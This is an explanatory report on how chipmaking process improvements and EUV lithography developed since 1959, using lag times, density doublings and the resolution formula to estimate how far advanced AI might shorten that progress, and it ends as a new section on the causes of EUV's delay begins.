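# Rebuilding Moore's law from scratch: how long chip-process progress took and how far AI could shorten it

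## How chips are made, and what rebuilding Moore's law would mean

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It describes what an industry achieved and is not a law of physics. Engineers kept the doubling going for more than half a century by printing finer patterns, using new materials, changing the shape of the transistor, cleaning the air in their factories and building better machines. Advanced AI could speed up some of this work. How much depends on how much of the time was spent thinking and how much was spent waiting for silicon to come out of the factory, for an ageing test to finish or for a machine to arrive.

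### From bare silicon to a chip

A transistor is an electronic switch. In the type used in modern processors, current runs through a short stretch of silicon between two terminals, the source and the drain. The voltage on a third terminal, the gate, determines whether current flows. Four transistors can form a NAND gate, a circuit whose output is off only when both inputs are on, and engineers can build any digital logic out of NAND gates. Silicon suits the job because its conductivity is between that of a good conductor and a good insulator, and adding small amounts of other elements changes how it conducts.

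Chips are made in a factory called a fab, on a wafer, a thin silicon disc that today usually measures 300 mm across and holds anything from a few dozen chips to thousands. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an introduction from the Dutch machine maker ASML, describes most of the process. One machine lays a thin film of material over the whole wafer (deposition), and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. In lithography, ultraviolet light passes through or bounces off a mask that carries the pattern for one layer, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. With the usual type of resist, the parts the light hits become soluble and wash away. Gases or a chemical bath then etch the pattern into the film where the resist no longer covers it. At some layers, a machine also fires charged atoms into the exposed silicon to change how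 it conducts (doping). The fab strips off the remaining resist, fills the gaps with metal or insulator, and polishes the surface flat, since the next image would blur on an uneven one. It then starts the next layer.

The lowest layers hold the transistors and the upper ones hold the wires that connect them. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Robots carry the wafers between machines through air with at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nm in each cubic metre, because one speck can ruin a chip. ASML gives hundreds of steps and Li gives thousands, probably because they count differently, but both give a total time of three to four months. At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, the separate pieces of silicon that go into packages.

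### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article that Moore's law comes from. He argued that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because the price of the silicon and its package is spread over more of them. But bigger circuits also fail more often, so beyond some size the cost per component rises again. The size with the lowest cost per component was about 50 components in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on little data; the Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, from 1959 to 1964.

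The forecast held up well enough that ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, could break the growth in components per chip into its causes. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) counted from the first planar transistor of 1959, the flat design that later chips built on. Sixteen annual doublings make a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways to waste less of the surface on gaps and isolation. In doublings, finer lines supplied five of the sixteen, larger chips a little over four, and cleverness between six and seven. Better design was therefore the largest source of the early progress. More thinking might speed up that sort of work, although somebody still had to make and test each design.

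That source was running out by 1975, when the densest memory chips had so little wasted space that Moore thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four. He expected the pace to slow to one doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and this became the standard version of Moore's law. The Computer History Museum adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which are less densely packed than memory chips.

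People now use "Moore's law" for at least three quantities, which no longer move together.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre. If engineers shrink the length and width of every feature by 30 percent, each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former area, so density roughly doubles.

Cost per transistor used to fall as density rose, because a finished chip cost about the same however many transistors it held. But cost per transistor levelled off around 2012, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026). *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025) attributes this to the cost of processing a given area of wafer, which now rises faster than density.

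A chip's speed depends on more than how its transistors are made. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and that performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes part of the gain to better chip designs and to arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, neither of which requires a better way of making transistors. A fast new AI chip is therefore weak evidence of progress in chipmaking itself, and transistor density is the closest measure of that progress.

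### Counting the doublings

Intel's 4004 processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, on a die of 12 square millimetres, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. NVIDIA's Blackwell AI processor had 208 billion in 2024, according to the company's own presentation, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024). That is about 90 million times as many, or 26.4 doublings in 53 years. On average, the count doubled every two years, almost exactly as Moore predicted in 1975.

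But Blackwell is also a much larger piece of silicon.

| | Intel 4004 (1971) | NVIDIA Blackwell (2024) | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2,300 | 208 billion | 90 million-fold | 26.4 |
| Silicon area | 12 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 133-fold | 7.1 |
| Transistors per mm² | about 190 | about 130 million | 680,000-fold | 19.4 |

Density alone doubled 19.4 times, or once every 2.7 years. One of the seven doublings in area came from joining two dies into a single processor. NVIDIA had little choice, since each die is already about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and the company's three previous generations of large AI chips all stayed between 814 and 826 square millimetres. Comparing only two chips gives a rough estimate, and the 4004 was unusually small (Intel describes it as one of the smallest microprocessors ever sold), which inflates the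 growth in area. Still, rebuilding the 26 doublings would take about 19 from denser transistors, and the rest could come from bigger chips, which require fewer defects.

### Four terms

A node is one generation of chipmaking process, and its name, such as "2 nm", no longer matches the size of any one feature of the chip. Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* gives the example of Intel's 22 nm node, which had gates 26 nm long and fins 8 nm wide. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to go through all its process steps. A learning cycle is one round of changing the process, running wafers, measuring them and deciding what to change next.

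Cycle time limits how often engineers can complete a learning cycle. John Coleman, who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, writes in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. If engineers have to wait three months for finished wafers, they get four full learning cycles a year, however fast they analyse the results. They can learn more from each cycle by trying many settings in parallel, and they can stop some wafers early to measure them. Much of the disagreement over what AI could do here is about how much these methods can help.

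### How to pose the question

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a procedure for questions of this kind. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) has three steps:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

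Epoch AI observed that almost nobody does this. Its staff could think of one public example, Damon Binder's work on energy production after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the work people can do). Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. Coleman's essay on chips comes close, but it is about how fast the world's chip output could grow, not how fast the process for making chips could improve.

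Epoch AI argues that estimates for weaker AI set a lower bound on what an AI far cleverer than any person could do, even if nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop something in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, and the estimate then mainly shows which abilities would matter.

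This method is easier to apply to Moore's law than to most of the technologies in Epoch AI's essay, which include near-light-speed space probes. People have already gone from the transistor of 1959 to the chip of 2024, so we know it is possible, and there are records of how long the parts took. Only doublings beyond 2024 are speculative. "Rebuilding Moore's law" can mean at least three things, depending on what the AI starts with.

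In the rediscovery case, AI starts with the knowledge and tools of 1959 and must discover everything that came later for itself. This is purely a thought experiment, since no such AI could run on the computers of 1959. The AI therefore has to be given the computers it runs on, but it may not take them apart and copy them.

In the reconstruction case, AI has today's published knowledge but none of today's chipmaking machines or trade secrets. Those secrets include the recipe for each process step, meaning machine settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature.

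In the continuation case, AI has today's knowledge, machines and fabs, and must deliver further doublings.

The three cases have different bottlenecks. In the rediscovery case, an AI has to search, dead ends included, and build each generation of tools with the one before. Reconstruction removes most of the search. The AI can read that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, prints the finest features, so it doesn't have to spend years on the alternatives that failed. It still has to build the machines, the suppliers' factories and the fabs, and then recover the recipes by running wafers. In the continuation case, the equipment already exists, but nobody has shown which ideas will work, and the easier improvements are gone. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, notes that the time between nodes is already increasing.

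The basis for comparison also changes. The compression factor is the time people took, or would take, divided by the time AI would take for the same progress. Suppose AI needed ten years in each case. People took 65 years to get from 1959 to the chip of 2024, so the factor for rediscovery would be 6.5. Five further doublings in ten years would only match the historical pace, for a factor of 1. But Kressel reports in *The end of Moore's Law?* that industry sources expect density to double only once in the next ten years. At that pace, people would need 50 years for five doublings, which would make the factor 5.

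### Two assumptions about AI

The second of Epoch AI's steps also needs an answer, and this report distinguishes two. One is digital workers alone, meaning AI that can do any job a skilled person could do through a computer, and that runs in many copies and works faster than people. Such AI can design transistors, trace defects, write control software, plan buildings and tell technicians what to do, but people still do the physical work. The other is digital workers with capable robots, which can also build, install and repair equipment as well as skilled technicians can. Coleman uses a similar pair of scenarios, in which AI does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed, first without humanoid robots and then with them.

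Coleman describes leading-edge fabs as already fully automated except for machine maintenance and repair, so robots would change less in a running fab than in building or equipping a new one. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on automating heavy industry, sorts the industry's tasks and finds that more than half would either become unnecessary or could be done by a remote worker, while about a third need movement and dexterity. It ranks installation, maintenance and repair among the hardest tasks to automate, because breakdowns are irregular and technicians often work by touch in cramped places. The author still expects robots to manage most of this work, partly because engineers can redesign equipment to suit them.

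Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that developers can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as they have trained it, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce by the million. An estimate that assumes capable robots therefore has to state whether they exist at the start or whether the AI must first build the industry that makes them.

Some waits are the same under both assumptions. For example, concrete made with present methods often needs about a month to reach full strength, whether or not robots are on the site. AI might find better methods, and Coleman lists concrete that hardens fully in hours among the discoveries that would change his mind.

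## The process improvements since 1959 and how long each took

New chipmaking techniques have usually taken ten years or more to go from their first laboratory demonstration to their first use in volume production. Yet a new generation of chips has come out every two or three years, because the industry develops several generations at once. The concept-to-production lag is therefore a poor guide to how long AI would need to repeat the whole sequence.

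### From the laboratory to the factory

The planar process had a very short lag. In the 1950s, transistor makers used a layer of oxide on the silicon as a mask and then removed it for fear of contaminants. Jean Hoerni, a physicist at Fairchild, wanted to leave the oxide in place to protect the junctions underneath, where differently doped regions of silicon meet. According to the Computer History Museum's *1959*, he wrote the idea down in December 1957, but Fairchild did not pursue it because it was busy getting its first products out. Hoerni showed a working planar transistor in March 1959, and Fairchild put one on sale in April 1960, 13 months after the demonstration and 28 months after he wrote down the idea.

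Ion implantation, which dopes silicon by firing charged atoms into it, took much longer. William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, applied for a patent on it in 1954, and Axcelis' *Ion Implantation in Silicon Technology* (2019) credits him with a remarkable grasp of the process even then. But production machines came out only in 1973, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, 19 years later. Part of the delay was technical. The beam damages the crystal, and Fair (2011), in *A Historical View of the Role of Ion-Implantation Defects*, writes that the idea of implanting the usual doping elements and then heating the silicon above 800 °C appeared only ten years after the patent. (Semiconductor Digest credits Shockley himself with finding that heat repairs the damage.)

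The rest of the delay had less to do with research than with the lack of need for Shockley's idea. Chipmakers already had furnaces that doped silicon by letting atoms diffuse into it. Furnaces were simpler, needed no vacuum and, according to Semiconductor Digest, were good enough for the devices of the time.

The table gives the lag for these two and for some later improvements. Most of the later production dates come from *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023), a history by the chairman of the industry's technology roadmap, and from *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019). Several of the starting dates and the lag for EUV come from a list in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical forecast of AI progress. A dash means that none of the histories cited here gives the figure.

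| Improvement | What it changed | First demonstration or proposal | First production | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar process | Leaves a protective oxide on the silicon | 1959 | 1960 | 1 |
| Ion implantation | Dopes silicon with a beam of charged atoms | 1954 | 1973 | 19 |
| Projection printing and steppers | Project the mask's image onto the wafer, later a small area at a time | — | steppers by 1983 | — |
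| Copper wiring | Replaces aluminium | — | 1997 | — |
| Strained silicon | Stretches or squeezes the crystal so that current flows more easily | 1992 | 2003 | 11 |
| High-k metal gates | Use a thicker insulator that leaks less | 1967 | 2007 | 40 |
| Immersion lithography | Prints through a layer of water | — | by 2012 | — |
| FinFETs | Stand the transistor's channel on edge | 1987 or 1998 | 2011 | 24 or 13 |
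| EUV lithography | Prints with 13.5 nm light | — | 2019 | about 25 |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Wrap the gate around the channel | — | 2022 | — |
| Backside power | Moves the power wiring to the back of the chip | — | planned for 2024–25 | — |

Chemical-mechanical polishing, which keeps each layer flat enough to print on, also belongs on the list, but the same histories do not date it.

Samsung began using gate-all-around transistors in 2022, but SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor* expected high-volume chips only in 2024 because yields were poor. Even the date of "first production" can therefore be uncertain by two years. For backside power, the table gives only a target date. TechInsights' *Pat Gelsinger Takes us on a Trip Down Memory Lane* describes Intel's plan to introduce it with a process called 20A.

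### How the starting date changes the lag

The FinFET's lag is 24 years if counted from a related three-sided gate in 1987, or 13 years if counted from the FinFET itself in 1998. The choice of starting point matters even more for high-k gates.

A thin insulator separates a transistor's gate from the channel below it. Engineers made this layer thinner with each generation, but electrons start to tunnel through it once it is only a few nanometres thick. In 1971, Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated that this leakage would become serious at about 5 nm. Gordon Moore believed him and by 1991 was asking what the industry would do about it. Gargini writes that nobody was willing to act. In 1998, chipmakers from five regions created a joint roadmap that made the problem a priority. Large government research programmes followed from 2001, and new gates went into production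 in 2007.

The lag is 40 years if counted from the first work on hafnium oxide, 36 from Mead's warning, 16 from Moore's question and 9 from the roadmap. For most of those 40 years, silicon oxide still worked, so nobody needed a replacement.

Counted from the start of serious work on the specific solution, high-k gates took about 9 years, strained silicon 11 and FinFETs 13, so the figures are much closer together. The starting dates are debatable, and 1998 in particular leaves out earlier research that the later teams could use. Still, a decade seems a fairer estimate of the development time than 25 or 40 years. It is also more relevant to the reconstruction case, where the need for a better insulator is known from the start and AI doesn't have to wait for the old one to fail.

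Even that decade included some delay. According to Gargini, university research typically comes at least ten years before industry needs it, but it usually goes unnoticed because companies concentrate on the next three to five years. An AI that had read every paper on transistors would be less likely to miss this research.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because it lists only successes while the rediscovery case includes dead ends. For example, lithography companies developed machines for 157 nm light and abandoned them when it became clear that immersion would do better.

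### Dennard scaling and its end

For about 30 years, engineers had a rule for designing the next transistor. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same factor, and the doping rises to match, the transistor gets faster and the power per unit of chip area stays the same. Robert Dennard and colleagues published the rule in a 1974 paper, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints.

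For a shrink to 0.7 of the previous size, the arithmetic is as follows:

- Each transistor takes up 0.49 of its former area, so twice as many fit.
- Voltage and current both fall to 0.7, and power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 0.49 of its former power.
- Power per unit of area is 0.49 / 0.49 = 1, the same as before.
- Switching delay depends on capacitance times voltage divided by current, or 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7, so circuits can run about 1.4 times as fast.

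Shrinking circuits by one generation of Dennard scaling made them faster and cut their power use. It also made each circuit cheaper, because more fit on a chip.

Chips run hotter if the voltage doesn't fall as transistors shrink. The power a circuit uses in switching is proportional to the product of its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its switching frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its previous length, which reduces capacitance by the same factor, and raise the speed 1.4-fold but leave the voltage alone. Each transistor then uses about as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1), but twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per unit of area doubles. After three such generations it would be eight times as high.

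Voltages could not keep falling because transistors leak some current even when they are off, and this leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Operating voltages fell from 5 volts before 1990 to about 1 volt, but *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* shows that they hardly moved between the early 2000s and the arrival of the FinFET, which leaks less. According to Keast (2006), the gate insulator had also reached its limit by then and stopped getting thinner in 2003, at about 1.2 nm, or three to four layers of molecules.

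The exact date depends on what one measures. In conference slides, the Intel engineer Kuhn (2009) puts the end at the 130 nm node, which came out around 2001, "and nobody noticed", because strained silicon made up for the loss at the next node. The heat became impossible to ignore a few years later. Power density peaked at the 65 nm node at around 100 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 70 for a light bulb's filament. Designers then stopped raising clock speeds and began putting several slower processor cores on each chip.

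If Moore's law means density, it continued without Dennard scaling. From the 90 nm node until at least 2019, the density of logic transistors still nearly doubled every two years on average, because designers accepted slower clocks and switched off parts of the chip that were not in use. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the blog *Shape of Code*, therefore goes too far in arguing that Moore's law requires Dennard scaling because chips would otherwise overheat.

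Doublings in density came to depend less on finer printing alone. In the decade to 2019, the spacing of the smallest patterns shrank to about 0.8 of its former size every two years, which by itself raises density by only 56 percent (1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.56). New shapes, materials and layouts supplied the rest, and by 2019 they had made density almost three times what finer patterns alone would have given. FinFETs, for example, saved area by turning part of the transistor upright, and chipmakers learned to put electrical contacts on top of gates instead of beside them.

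While Dennard's rule held, engineers knew the next transistor would be roughly a smaller version of the current one. They still had to find ways to print it, which was hard. After the rule failed, a new generation often also needed an invention, and work on it had to begin about ten years earlier.

### Six generations at once

New generations came out about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years later on, according to Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*. To keep that up when each one takes 12 years to develop, the industry has to start work long before the previous generation is finished. The number in progress is the lag divided by the interval between generations:

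12 years / 2 years = 6 generations

In 2000, for example, engineers would have been working on the generations due in 2002, 2004, 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012. If generations came three years apart, four would be in progress. The real projects overlapped similarly. In 2002, researchers were working on strained silicon (one year from production), high-k gates (five years), FinFETs (nine years) and EUV (seventeen years).

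A shorter lag therefore does not automatically speed up Moore's law. Suppose AI cut the lag from 12 years to 6 but companies still started one new generation every two years. Three generations would be in progress instead of six, and new chips would still come out every two years. Each planned technology would arrive six years sooner, a one-time gain. To raise the pace permanently, companies would also have to start new generations more often or make each one a bigger step.

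It also means that the sum of the lags is a poor measure of the total time. The six lags in the table add up to between 109 and 120 years, depending on the date used for the FinFET, but all of that work was done in the 65 years from 1954 to 2019.

The total time depends on which improvements have to wait for others. Three improvements that need 12 years each would take 12 years in total if teams could start them all at once, 36 if each could start only when the one before was in production, and 24 if each needed only the results from the first six years of the one before. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another determines the total time, so AI that speeds up only work outside this chain does not shorten it.

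Some improvements depended on earlier ones for technical reasons. Kuhn, in *Moore's Law Past 32nm*, expected that any future transistor would still need strained silicon, but warned that strain is hard to create and keep in transistors with several gates, such as the FinFET, because they have many free surfaces. The FinFET's developers therefore had to make strain work again in a new shape.

Others are financial, because a company can pay for the next generation only if the present one earns enough. Gargini recalls that Intel's Andy Grove compared the business to a gambler who puts all his winnings on the next bet. This constraint would matter much less to an AI project with secure funding, but however much money the project had, its engineers would still have to wait for the fab to finish a wafer before they could study it.

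### The roadmap

Overlapping generations are hard to organise when different companies make the chips, the machines and the materials. A new lithography machine is of little use without a suitable resist, and the suppliers of both have to start work years before they can sell anything. To coordinate this work, the industry published a roadmap with target dates.

An American roadmap from the 1990s, which appears in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), laid out six generations at three-year intervals, from features of 0.5 micrometres (500 nm) in 1992 to 0.10 micrometres in 2007. It set targets for each generation's chip size, memory per chip and wafer processing cost. The international version of 1998 extended the effort to Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. According to Zeitzoff, more than 800 experts from companies, universities and research consortia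 mapped out the next 15 years.

Leading chipmakers could move faster than the American roadmap. In 2007, when it called for 100 nm features, Intel was already producing its 45 nm node, about two generations ahead, though node names are only a rough guide to feature size.

It is harder to say how much time the roadmap saved. Gargini credits it with finally mobilising the industry to replace the old transistor gate, and the dates are consistent with this, though he chaired the organisation that succeeded the roadmap. His account also shows the roadmap's limits, since Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, declined to build prototypes of the new transistors even though the roadmap called for them. IMEC, then a little-known research institute in Belgium, built them instead.

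Intel had earlier saved time through organisational changes alone. Around 1989 it was four years behind its Japanese competitors. It then required its factories to adopt each new process from the development group without changing anything, a policy known as "copy exactly". According to Gargini, this shortened each cycle by a year and helped Intel move to a new process every two years. The policy also made wafers more expensive, because the factories could no longer adjust the process to cut costs.

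### The EPIC centre

Applied Materials, the largest maker of chipmaking equipment, now hopes to save much more time in a similar way. In October 2026 it opened the EPIC centre in Silicon Valley, where chipmakers' engineers work alongside its own and get early access to new machines. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future* that the company expects this to cut the time from concept to commercialisation from 10–12 years to as little as six. The partners include Intel, TSMC, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix. Applied Materials puts the investment at $5 billion, but Holloway (2026) notes in *Applied Materials Opens EPIC Center, But $5bn Figure Is Fuzzy* that this is what the centre could grow to, not what the company has spent.

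In an earlier announcement, Applied Materials (2026) blamed the long lag on a "serial compartmentalized process". Roughly, this means one company finishes its part before the next begins, so a chipmaker may discover late that a new machine causes problems in the steps that follow. If the equipment maker and chipmaker work on the machine together from the start, they can find such problems while the machine is still easy to change.

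If the company is right, four to six of the 10 to 12 years are spent waiting for other organisations and doing work that better information would have prevented. Eliminating those years would give a compression factor of 1.7 to 2 without advanced AI.

This is a target, though, set by a company that sells equipment. "As little as six" describes the best case, and the baseline is also uncertain, since the February announcement gave the usual time as up to 15 years. A project that began when the centre opened could not confirm the six-year figure before 2032. Intel's "copy exactly" is better evidence that reorganising the work can save time, but it saved one year rather than six.

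AI could do a lot of the coordination, such as passing on test results and checking how a change in one step affects the others, but companies would still have reasons to keep secrets. Sematech stalled in its first years because no member wanted to hand over its best processes. At the EPIC centre, Micron and SK Hynix, which compete in memory chips, will each have a private test facility. A single AI-run organisation that owned every stage of the work would not have this problem.

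The target also affects how to measure AI's contribution in the continuation case. If people can cut the lag from today's 12 years to six by working side by side, an AI that needs three years has a compression factor of 2. Measuring against today's 12 years would overstate that factor as 4.

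## How lithography came to print smaller features

EUV lithography reached volume production in 2019, 33 years after a Japanese researcher presented the first images made with it. Researchers at AT&T had printed 50 nm features by 1990, long before any factory needed them. Most of the next 29 years went into building a machine that could print such features fast enough to pay for itself. EUV is therefore a good case for studying how much of a long delay came from a lack of ideas.

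### The resolution formula

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, which Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, write as:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

For a dense row of lines, the feature size is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the last lens or mirror sends to the wafer. In a vacuum it is the sine of the angle between the edge of the cone and its axis, so it cannot exceed 1. Immersion machines reach 1.35 because the water under the lens multiplies the sine by water's refractive index, about 1.44 for 193 nm light. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask, the resist and the angle at which light strikes the mask. For dense lines, k1 cannot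 fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

| Machine | Wavelength / aperture | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.32 | At the limit, k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm immersion, aperture 1.35 | 143 nm | 46 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, aperture 0.33 | 41 nm | 13 nm | 10 nm |
| High-aperture EUV, 0.55 | 25 nm | 8 nm | 6 nm |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* gives resolutions of 13 nm and 8 nm for the two EUV machines, both consistent with a k1 of 0.32.

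Engineers can lower k1 partly through design work, such as writing software that adjusts the mask's pattern to compensate for blur. But going from 0.32 to the limit would shrink features by only 22 percent. A wider aperture or a shorter wavelength requires a new machine. The industry moved from 436 nm light in the 1980s to 193 nm in several steps, which shortened the wavelength by a total factor of 2.3. The step from 193 nm to EUV shortened it by a factor of 14.

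Chipmakers also got around the formula's limit with multi-patterning. They split one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and print them in turn, so the finished lines are closer together than a single exposure allows. This takes more steps and costs more, but it works with 193 nm machines.

### From the first images to volume production

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum, but ordinary mirrors reflect almost none of it. Russian research in the 1970s suggested a solution, a mirror made of many thin layers whose weak reflections add up. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected images with such mirrors and presented them in 1986. Naulleau (2019), in *EUV Lithography*, gives their resolution as 4 micrometres, which was coarser than the features on chips of the time. AT&T reached 50 nm four years later. Both groups used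 light from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator.

Few people believed in the idea. When AT&T's Bell Laboratories made a proposal to the US government in 1986, the reviewers rejected its premise, writing that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres (100 nm) (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). IBM and NTT were then working on a different method, which used X-rays to cast a shadow of the mask on the wafer. They later gave it up because they could not solve the problems with its masks.

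Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got such a hostile reception at a conference that he vowed never to talk about extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography again, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML. William Brinkman of Bell Laboratories called him a week later and went on to secure US Department of Energy funding for the work. Intel committed $200 million in 1992. In 1993, researchers changed the method's name from "soft X-ray projection lithography" to "extreme ultraviolet", partly to distance themselves from the failing X-ray method.

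In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a company, EUV LLC, to pay three national laboratories to develop EUV lithography. Gwyn and Wurm (2008) write in *EUV LLC* that the programme was planned for three years and ran for six. It cost $300 million, paid by the industry, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation*. The laboratories unveiled a complete prototype, the Engineering Test Stand, in April 2001. When Sandia announced the prototype, it expected processors made with EUV in 2005–2006.

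ASML had started its own programme in 1997 and began working with EUV LLC in 1999. In 2001 it gave a small team modest resources to build a prototype, and in 2006 it shipped the first two, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. Jos Benschop, who ran ASML's programme, had once predicted volume production that year. The first prototype took more than 21 hours to expose one wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. A pre-production machine went to Samsung in 2010, and the first production model followed in 2013. ASML did not have a light source strong enough for 125 wafers an hour until 2018. In 2019 Samsung sold the first product with EUV-made chips, a phone.

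Potter (2025) notes in *How ASML Got EUV* that American institutions spent hundreds of millions of dollars on EUV, and Hofman puts the cost of the whole effort in the billions. The lag of about 25 years given earlier for EUV fits a start in 1994, when the United States set up a national EUV programme. The lag is 33 years if counted from Kinoshita's images.

### The light source

Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* calls the lack of a strong enough light source "by far the main reason" that EUV missed its planned start around 2010. Neither lamps nor lasers can supply the light directly, so ASML's source makes it from tin:

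1. A nozzle shoots out 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres wide.
2. A weak laser pulse, the pre-pulse, spreads each droplet into a wider and thinner target.
3. A much stronger pulse turns the target into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light.
4. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

Researchers had first tried firing lasers at a rotating solid cylinder, then at thin tapes, sprays and jets. They chose droplets because they left the least debris. ASML and its supplier Cymer then raised the light source's power, as Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues describe in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*. The table gives the power the source could hold steady enough for printing.

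| Period | Main change | Laser energy converted to EUV | Steady power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | The droplet itself sets off the laser | 0.8% | 10 W |
| 2011–12 | A small separate laser starts and shapes each pulse | 1% | 30 W |
| 2013 | Pre-pulse | 2.5% | 50 W |
| From 2014 | A fourth amplifier, and mirrors to focus the beam | — | 40 W, later 100 W |
| 2015–16 | Stronger starting laser and amplifiers | over 5% | 210 W |

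In the first design, each droplet acted as one of the laser's own mirrors, so the laser fired exactly when the droplet was in place. This was simple, but stray reflections drained the laser's energy and nobody could control the shape of the pulse. A separate starting laser fixed both problems. Most of each pulse still missed the droplet, which was much smaller than the beam, until engineers added the pre-pulse. They then added an amplifier because the laser was too weak, and replaced the lenses with mirrors because the lenses performed poorly when the stronger beam heated them.

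A trade report, *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*, describes a demonstration of 250 W, the level chipmakers had long said they needed. ASML's *Our business strategy* dates this level to 2018, probably because turning the demonstration into a product took time. ASML had a 500 W prototype by 2022. In April 2025 it demonstrated 1,000 W, mainly by doubling the original droplet rate to 100,000 a second.

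### The mirrors, the vacuum and the masks

The source has to be so strong because the mirrors waste most of its light. Each mirror is a stack of more than 100 layers, and SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* gives the thickness of each layer as less than 4 nm. A mirror reflects at most about 67 to 70 percent of the light, so after ten reflections at 67 percent, only about 2 percent is left (0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). Small improvements in the coating matter a lot, since raising each mirror's reflectivity to 70 percent would get about one and a half times as much light to the wafer. With other losses included, Fomenkov and colleagues calculate that a 200 W source delivers about 0.55 W to the wafer. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* puts the source's power supply at about 1 MW, so roughly one part in two million of the electricity reaches the wafer as light.

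ASML had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but it took them off its list of critical problems once the German company Zeiss showed it could make them.

Many materials release gas in a vacuum, which can contaminate the mirrors, so ASML had to reconsider which materials it could use and how to clean them.

Tin was the worst contaminant. Every exploding droplet throws tin towards the collector, which faces upwards, so tin can also drip onto it. The engineers filled the chamber with low-pressure hydrogen, which slows the flying tin. Some hydrogen molecules split into single atoms, and four of these combine with a tin atom to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. But stannane breaks down when it touches tin-covered surfaces and deposits its tin there, so the pumps have to remove it quickly.

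The early target was for critical parts to last 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years. By 2017, collectors had survived more than 100 billion pulses, which is about 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second.

An EUV mask is also a layered mirror, with the circuit pattern in a light-absorbing material on top. A flaw buried in the layers can show up on every chip printed with the mask, so mask makers needed new ways to make, inspect and repair masks. VerWey lists more than a dozen companies that supply the machines and materials for this work.

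### The causes of the delay

These histories do not break down the 33 years by cause, and the causes overlapped, but we can still judge where faster thinking would have helped.

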